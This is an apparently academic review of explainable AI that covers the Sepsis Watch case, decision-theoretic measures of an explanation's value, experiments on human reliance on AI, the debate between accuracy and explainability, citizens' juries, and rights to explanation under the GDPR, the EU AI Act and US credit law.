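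People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. The better Sara understands the model, the more easily she can game it, which the bank may not want. An explanation that compares her with a similar past applicant could reveal that person's data. An examiner investigating an old decision needs to see the explanation Sara got at the time and rerun the model as it was then, which is expensive if the bank keeps updating it. A past borrower might want to know what would happen if the bank deleted her records. A neural network would not change until the bank retrained it, but a method that compares each applicant directly with stored cases would change at once.

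### The sepsis tool

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how they introduced an opaque model at Duke University's hospital. Their tool, Sepsis Watch, uses a neural network to estimate each adult patient's risk of developing sepsis every hour. Patients whose estimated risk is above 60% appear in red on a nurse's tablet. About one in five of them has sepsis or soon will. The nurse phones the doctor in charge, who decides whether to treat.

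The team didn't prioritize explaining the scores, because US regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever caused it. It was also unclear what a good explanation would refer to, because medicine has no single accepted definition of sepsis and experts who review the same case often disagree about whether the patient has it.

Nyrup and Robinson present this as clinicians' lack of interest in what caused a patient's sepsis. Sendak and colleagues themselves report only a design decision by a team that included clinicians. They don't report asking the hospital's doctors whether they wanted to know the cause.

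The team gave staff a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", inspired by medicine labels, instead of explaining individual scores. It covered the model's inputs, intended use and performance. On emergency visits from after the training period, the model had a 0.94 chance of ranking a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. The team warned staff not to use the model in intensive care without further testing, and to stop using it if its performance got worse. They also stated that the model gave no rationale for high scores.

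Doctors still wanted reasons, and nurses began reading the patient's chart before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The design team had not planned this. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions needed to be explainable but the model's outputs did not.

A nurse might explain a model's output by pointing to a patient's falling blood pressure when the model had responded to something else in the records. The error wouldn't matter much to a doctor deciding whether the patient needs treatment, since low blood pressure is relevant in any case, but it would mislead a developer trying to find out why the model kept missing certain patients.

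The case study, written by people who had also built or evaluated the tool, draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. They didn't compare the tool with a version that explained its scores, and a trial of the tool's effect on patients was still under way. So the study is good evidence that a hospital can put an unexplained model into routine use, but it can't show whether explanations would have made the tool better.

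### What an explanation is worth to an ideal reasoner

If every cause of sepsis leads to the same treatment, learning the cause can't change what a doctor does. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) builds a general theory on this idea, in which an explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves someone's decisions.

Like Harding and colleagues, they start from a decision problem, here with a probability for each state of the world s and a utility u(a, s) for each action a in that state. For any body of evidence V, they then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do on average:

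R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

The reasoner sees the evidence, works out how likely each state now is, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The value of the evidence is R(V) minus R(∅), where R(∅) is the score of an ideal reasoner who knows only how common each state is.

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing has a fixed utility, say 0.5. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above one half. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else never orders a biopsy and scores 0.5. Now suppose that half of all patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and that 70% of these patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. A doctor who knows this and can see the X-rays orders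 biopsies only for patients with shadows, and scores

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

The X-rays are worth 0.1.

Next, the hospital buys a model that predicts the disease from the X-ray, along with a tool that highlights the part of the image that mattered most to the prediction. According to Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1, the highlighting is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the X-ray and the prediction:

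R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

X is the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation. The tool computes Z from X and Ŷ, so once someone has both, Z gives them no further information about whether the patient is ill. By the same argument, the prediction adds no information for an ideal reasoner who has everything the model used to make it.

Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of the actual audience. A junior doctor who can't make out shadows on an X-ray will score 0.5. An explanation that highlights the shadows could raise her score by 0.1, to 0.6, but would not improve the ideal reasoner's score.

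Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of the ideal. Some, like the junior doctor, get only a blurred version of the evidence. Others form the right beliefs but are careless in choosing what to do, and an explanation may help them judge whether to go along with the model. Someone who doesn't know how X-rays or predictions relate to the disease cannot assess either the prediction or the explanation. He can benefit only from being told something directly about the patient's condition, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. This last case is a formal counterpart of what Nyrup and Robinson call a lack of domain knowledge.

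But the proposition applies only when the reasoner already knows how inputs and predictions relate to the state in question, and the explanation depends only on the input and the prediction. Sara wants to know about the bank's model, not a hidden fact about a patient. A counterfactual explanation shows her what the model would do with a different form. However well she reasons, she can't deduce that from her own form and the refusal unless she already knows the model. An explanation can therefore give even an ideal reasoner new information if the reasoner is uncertain about the model.

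One of Guo and colleagues' own demonstrations seems to be of this kind. An auditor reads text that a small language model wrote, along with descriptions of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, and has to decide whether the model was trained on toxic comments. The top three features contained almost all the information that an ideal auditor could use. The actual auditor, another language model standing in for a person, was no more accurate with one or two features than with none, and only four percentage points more accurate with five.

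### Measured effects on decisions

Guo and colleagues also applied their method to chest X-rays and other hospital records. The disease was heart dysfunction, and doing nothing had a utility of 0.5. The patients' information raised an ideal reasoner's score by about 0.12, or roughly 25%. That is the most any method of explanation could add by helping an ideally placed user get everything out of the data.

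They then calculated how much an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing only an explanation. Examples of similar patients gave a larger gain than LIME or Shapley scores, but all the gains were far below 0.12. To benefit fully, a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the patient's records.

Guo and colleagues simulated doctors' decisions with a rule-based program that read labels from radiology reports, so no real doctors took part. The simulated doctors left nearly all the value in the data unused (about 0.12), but this may reflect the crudeness of the program more than the abilities of real doctors.

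Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with people. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) when the words that mattered most to the model were highlighted, and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews. It also rose by 7 points (3 to 10) when random words were highlighted.

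Random highlighting gives no information about what the model responded to. People are poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so anything that made them more willing to follow the AI might have helped. The random highlighting was still a valuable explanation by Guo and colleagues' definition. Baron would deny that it was an explanation at all, because anyone who thought the highlighted words caused the prediction would be mistaken. A measure based only on decisions, like Harding and colleagues' scoring of messages, can't detect this difference unless it also includes decisions that the false belief makes worse.

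In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than two points. Most people can already recognise a positive review, and the explanations contained little that could have improved their judgment. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, to find out what they don't yet know.

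Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis as evidence that explanations don't significantly improve decisions, and describe it as covering 370 studies. The meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

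That is an average over very different tasks and people, and results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Their finding is evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions, but it doesn't show whether a particular explanation helps a particular audience.

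How well people and AI performed together depended heavily on the people's ability. When people were better at a task than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

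### "If" and "because"

An explainer also has to choose how to phrase an explanation. Psychologists compared two phrasings in four online experiments with 720 people in total. Participants saw 16 decisions, each with an explanation, from an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read what the researchers called causal explanations, for example that she was under the limit because she had drunk little. Everyone then judged 16 new cases without the app's help.

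Half of the groups saw the same cases disguised as decisions about whether chemicals were safe to handle, with unfamiliar technical terms in place of body weight and units of alcohol. In two of the experiments, the app's decisions and explanations were all wrong.

| People | The app | Task | Which phrasing people found more helpful | Which phrasing led to more accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
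| 177 | Correct | Predict the app's decision | "If" | No difference |
| 173 | Correct | Decide for themselves | "If", but not significantly | "If" |
| 184 | Wrong | Predict the app's decision | No difference | No difference |
| 186 | Wrong | Decide for themselves | No difference | No difference |

"Accurate" here means agreeing with the app, even when the app was wrong. The first result matches earlier experiments with the same drink-driving app in showing that people can feel they understand more without actually understanding more. In those experiments, people were more satisfied with "if" explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better.

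When people made their own decisions, "if" had a small and uneven advantage, improving accuracy on eight of the 16 cases and reducing it on six. "If" worked better when the right answer was that it was safe to go ahead, and "because" worked better when it was unsafe. In both situations, the better phrasing was the one that mentioned the danger of being over the limit, either as something that would have happened ("if") or as something that was true ("because").

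Familiarity with the topic made a clearer difference than phrasing. In the first experiment, people correctly predicted 66% of the app's decisions about alcohol and 56% of its decisions about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. When the app was wrong, they agreed with it less often about alcohol (42%) than about chemicals (52%), apparently because they relied on what they knew about drinking. The experiments had no group that saw the decisions without explanations, so they can't show how much either phrasing helped.

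They also can't settle whether explanations need causal structure. "She was under the limit because she had drunk little" and "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more" both show that the result depended on how much she drank, but neither gives a causal model of how the body processes alcohol. To test whether causes matter, researchers would have to give some people an explanation citing the feature the app used and others an explanation citing a feature merely correlated with it, then ask about cases where the two features predict different results.

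## How the consequences of error change what must be explained

Nobody in those experiments got into a car because of the drink-driving app's mistakes. In real use, a wrong output can cause someone to lose a job, be refused a loan or die. When there is more to lose, some people think it is more important to understand a model before acting on it, while others think it is more important to use whichever model makes the fewest mistakes, even if nobody understands it.

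### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued for the second view in 2019, and Buijsman replied in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026).

London starts with why we expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain design because engineers know in detail what makes bridges stand or fall. Doctors rarely have such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. They also adjust treatments for patients who differ from those in clinical trials, using judgments that they can't fully explain and that an equally qualified colleague might not share.

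Explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. Another theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, which also harmed patients. London thinks relying too much on plausible theories made it harder to find out whether the treatments worked.

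London concludes that when we know little about the underlying causes, careful testing is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation is. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests. London calls the preference for the simpler model a "lethal prejudice" unless that model has some benefit that makes up for these errors.

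London, though, argues that a high score on old records isn't enough, and that regulators should allow a system only for the specific tasks on which it has been tested. The tests should include trials that compare the system with standard care and measure what happens to patients. On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective shows the danger of using a model for a task its data can't support, not a general need for readable models.

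London's medical examples are a stronger argument against requiring explanations to give mechanisms than against requiring them to give causes. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still know that taking it relieves pain, and that causal claim would satisfy Woodward. The examples also concern causes in the patient's body rather than the causes of a model's diagnosis. Even if nobody understands a disease, a doctor can change one entry in a patient's record, rerun the model, and learn whether the diagnosis depended on that entry. London doubts that this is worth much, since the associations a model uses may not correspond to anything a doctor could treat. That is a good objection when the doctor is choosing a treatment, but the test can still help someone find a typing error in the record.

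*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. If they ignore the more accurate system, its accuracy won't help their patients. A hospital therefore has a practical reason to consider this preference, whether or not it is wise.

### How many errors explanations would have to catch

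Suppose an opaque system and an explainable one each make 1,000 decisions. The opaque system makes 50 errors and the explainable one makes 80. If nobody corrects any of them, the opaque system is better by 30 errors. The explainable system does better only if its explanations let people find and reverse more than 30 (37.5%) of its 80 errors.

This assumes that nobody catches the opaque system's errors, that all errors are equally bad and that reversing an error undoes all the harm. The last assumption is often false. If r is the share of errors that people find and reverse, and u is the share of the harm that a reversal undoes, the explainable system does better when

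80 × (1 − r × u) < 50

or when r × u is more than 0.375. If a reversal undoes only half the harm, people have to catch more than 75% of the errors. If it undoes less than 37.5%, the explainable system does worse even if they catch every error.

Now suppose one pair of systems diagnoses acute strokes and another pair shortlists job applicants. In each pair, explanations let people find 60% of the explainable system's errors. A doctor who discovers the next day that the system missed a stroke can't restore the brain tissue that has died, so suppose finding the error undoes 10% of the harm. An employer who discovers a mistaken rejection before filling the job can still interview the applicant, so suppose finding that error undoes 90%. In the table, the harm from one uncorrected error is 1.

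| | Errors found | Harm undone when found | Harm left, explainable system | Harm left, opaque system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute stroke | 60% | 10% | 75.2 | 50 |
| Job application | 60% | 90% | 36.8 | 50 |

The opaque system is better for strokes and the explainable one is better for job applications because the two cases differ in how many errors people can find and how much of the harm they can still undo. Missing a stroke is much worse than missing an interview, but making every error a hundred times worse would multiply both systems' total harm by a hundred and leave their order unchanged. The size of the harm does affect how much money and effort to spend on preventing errors.

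The result for strokes would change if the explanation helped before anyone acted. Suppose the system marks where it detects a blockage on the scan, and a radiologist can check the mark in a few seconds. An error she catches does no harm, so she would need to catch only a little over 37.5% of the explainable system's errors. An urgent decision therefore needs an explanation that a trained person can check at once. A longer explanation the next day would be too late for this patient, though it might help developers prevent future errors.

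For the job applications, the calculation overestimates how many errors people will look for, because applicants shortlisted by mistake have no reason to complain, unlike those who were rejected. If half of the 80 errors are mistaken rejections and a reversal undoes all the harm, applicants would have to get more than 30 of those 40 rejections (75%) reversed. People can also use an explanation to overturn a correct decision. If that happened ten times in 1,000 decisions, people would have to catch 50% of all errors instead of 37.5%.

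The example also assumes that making a system explainable reduces its accuracy. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. If an explainable system makes no more errors than an opaque one, every error its explanations help to correct is a gain.

### Buijsman's reasons for requiring explanations

Buijsman first accepts, for the sake of argument, that results are what matter. For patients and applicants, those results are the final decisions, which a person usually makes in high-stakes settings. An accurate system improves these decisions only if people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

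People often rely on a system too little or too much. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could change their minds. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without the system. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua found too much reliance among 181 professional recruiters who evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort and relied on it too much.

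So an opaque system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions could lead to many more than 50 wrong decisions once people use it. Explanations would not necessarily prevent this. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people feature scores or counterfactuals usually improves their decisions little or not at all, which fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But in such studies, these explanations also tend not to help participants predict what the system will do. Buijsman infers that the explanations failed to make the systems understandable, and that the studies therefore provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve.

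That is a reasonable interpretation, but it weakens the practical case. If current methods don't produce understanding, a hospital can't get the benefits of understanding by buying them. The better evidence comes from a few experiments in which explanations made a difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues, and de Jong and colleagues, found that people overrelied on a system less often when the explanation made its answer easier to check. Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped.

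Buijsman's second argument about results is that explanations help people correct decisions after they have been made. A bank might have the wrong income for Sara, or not know about an inheritance, or treat her suburb as a sign that she won't repay. She can find the first two mistakes by learning what data the bank used. To object to the third, she has to know how the model used her data. Developers also need to know why a system fails in order to repair it. They can sometimes guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but many failures are more subtle. Buijsman admits that explanations may help less here than one would hope, because developers can often do little except retrain the model.

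Other reasons don't depend on results. Buijsman calls these procedural and collects them from several philosophers. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to the information they need to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to hold others to account for mistakes. Vaassen argues that people who don't know how decisions about them are made have less control over their lives. Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations, even if they use the power well.

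The arithmetic above leaves out all of these reasons. A job applicant could reasonably want to know why an employer rejected her even if no appeal ever succeeded. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and known biases would meet part of the demand but wouldn't help her challenge her own rejection. Buijsman doesn't say how many additional errors would be worth accepting to give her that ability, and without an answer, the procedural reasons aren't enough to choose between the two systems.

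### Explaining the decision and not the system

Buijsman tries to avoid the choice by arguing that people need an explanation of the *decision*. They can have one even when an opaque system helped to make the decision, provided that the system played a suitable role.

One example is a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. The system automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who evaluate them without its help. An employee who rejects a claim can explain why without mentioning the AI. Another example is a system for sepsis that suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and a woman was called back if either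 found something suspicious. This detected more cancers than the usual examination by two radiologists and took less work.

A bank could copy the insurer by approving the safest loans automatically and having a loan officer decide the others without seeing the model's score. If the officer refused Sara, he could tell her why and she could argue with him, but his explanation might be a rationalisation. London points out that people can usually justify a decision afterwards in several ways, none of which need be the real reason. Nor could the bank check the officer's decision by rerunning it with a different suburb, as it could with an opaque model.

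The insurer's arrangement also leaves unexplained why the system pays some claimants at once and sends others to an employee, which makes them wait longer. If people from one suburb always had to wait, they would have good reason to ask about the AI.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, its results give no grounds for objecting to it. For acute strokes, this brings Buijsman close to London's position. Both would want a trial in which doctors use the system on real patients, since only a trial would show whether the system is still accurate when people rely on it.

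### What two citizens' juries chose

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. Over five days, each jury of 18 ordinary people heard from experts, discussed the question and reached a conclusion. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

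In *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, the jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, system B was 85% accurate and gave a partial one, and system C was 95% accurate and gave none. A full explanation let people trace the system's reasoning from start to finish. A partial one identified the important variables but not how they mattered.

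Jurors voted on four uses of these systems. The last was selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

| | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial explanation | C: 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

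In the stroke and kidney cases, jurors wanted the most accurate system. They thought explanations could come later and would be of limited use, because patients couldn't change the factors involved. One group compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came up. In the cases about job applicants and offenders, jurors wanted explanations that would help people challenge a decision, improve their chances next time or check for bias.

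These reasons fit the idea that the chance to correct an error matters as well as the error's size. Urgency can't fully explain the jurors' choices, because they thought speed was less critical for matching kidneys than for diagnosing strokes, yet they chose system C even more often for kidneys.

Jurors chose system A for offenders even though it would make 250 errors in 1,000 decisions and C would make 50. A's explanations would have to let people reverse more than 80% of its errors for it to produce fewer wrong decisions than C. For B, the figure would be about 67%. The jurors may have expected people to catch that many, or they may have had procedural reasons that an error count doesn't capture. Some also doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend. For job applicants, jurors cared less about accuracy because they didn't think there was always one best person for the job,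 and a figure like 95% accuracy doesn't mean much without a right answer.

Van der Veer and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison between medicine and other fields. The witnesses for the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke patients. The witnesses for the other two scenarios were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. This may have affected how jurors weighed accuracy against explanation. The two juries also differed over job applicants. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems.

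The ICO also discussed the results with people who build, buy or oversee AI systems. Data scientists said that an explanation meant to help people challenge a decision or change their behaviour has to justify the decision truthfully. They contrasted this with explanations that only list causes or that misrepresent the reasons to appease someone. Krishnan draws the same distinction between a cause and a justification.

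### Surveys on stakes and scarcity

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked similar questions of 2,475 people in seven studies. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 different uses, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures.

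The researchers varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was allocating, such as vaccines, jobs or seats on a flight. Participants rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high (an effect of 0.33 standard deviations) and when the resource was scarce (0.19). Their ratings hardly depended on how accurate the AI was. Even for a system that was right 90% of the time, they rated explanations as more than moderately important.

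People's answers changed when they had to trade explainability against accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues gave them a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. On average, people favoured accuracy. They moved the slider further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions under which they had most wanted explanations.

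When much depends on a decision, people want it to be right and want to know the reasons for it. These preferences are consistent, and people can rate both as very important until they have to choose between them. A survey finding that people want explanations in high-stakes cases is therefore poor evidence that they would accept more errors to get them.

The effect of the stakes on the trade-off was also fragile. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, the effects shrank to 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations, though participants still preferred accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues suspect that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned "mistakes", may have made accuracy more attractive.

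The jurors were more willing to give up accuracy for explanations, at least outside medicine. They had five days to hear the case for them, and the three systems they chose from were less extreme than the ends of a slider. Neither study shows which system would have served people better, because all the systems were imaginary and their errors affected no one.

### What the law asks for

European law gives people a right to some explanations of automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. It told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which didn't explain the score. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of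 other scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complicated they are. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The court added that the Vienna court that referred the case could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

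Under the words "actually applied", the company can't give a reassuring explanation about savings when the model used the applicant's suburb. The Court therefore requires the company to give the causes of the output, in Baron's sense, but not the causes of missed payments. The Court also judges the explanation by its audience and purpose, as the pragmatic account would, and rejects the idea that complete information is enough. The suggestion about different data describes something very like a counterfactual explanation. As Baron warned, though, such an explanation can leave out the feature that someone wants to contest.

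The stakes of a decision determine whether the right to an explanation applies, but not how much must be explained. The right covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. CK's case reached the Court over a contract worth 10 euros a month.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including some used in employment, education and access to essential services. Under Article 86, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety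 or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 requires an explanation of what caused a decision, which a person may have made with the AI's help. If a recruiter used a score to reject someone, the explanation should cover what the score contributed but needn't describe how the model works inside. This is close to Buijsman's proposal to explain decisions instead of systems, although Buijsman would prefer the recruiter not to rely on such a score.

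It is less clear when people can use the right. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new version of *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date hasn't moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A rejected applicant could argue that the right already exists, and an employer could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

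In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, as van der Veer and colleagues note. The refusal notice must state the principal reasons, so it too concerns what led to the lender's decision rather than what causes people to default.

| Duty | What someone must explain | Causes of what? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The automated result |
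| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The decision, even if a person made it |
| US credit notices | The principal reasons for the refusal | The lender's refusal |

It can be hard to decide which reasons are "principal" when either of two would have been enough, as with the bank rule that excluded Sara both for her suburb and for her savings and accounts. A notice that gave only one of these reasons would be true but could mislead her.

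Even a complete list of reasons may not be enough for a loan applicant to show that the bank was wrong to refuse her. To show that her suburb shouldn't have counted, she would need to know whether people from there default more often and why, and the bank is much more likely than she is to have the relevant records.
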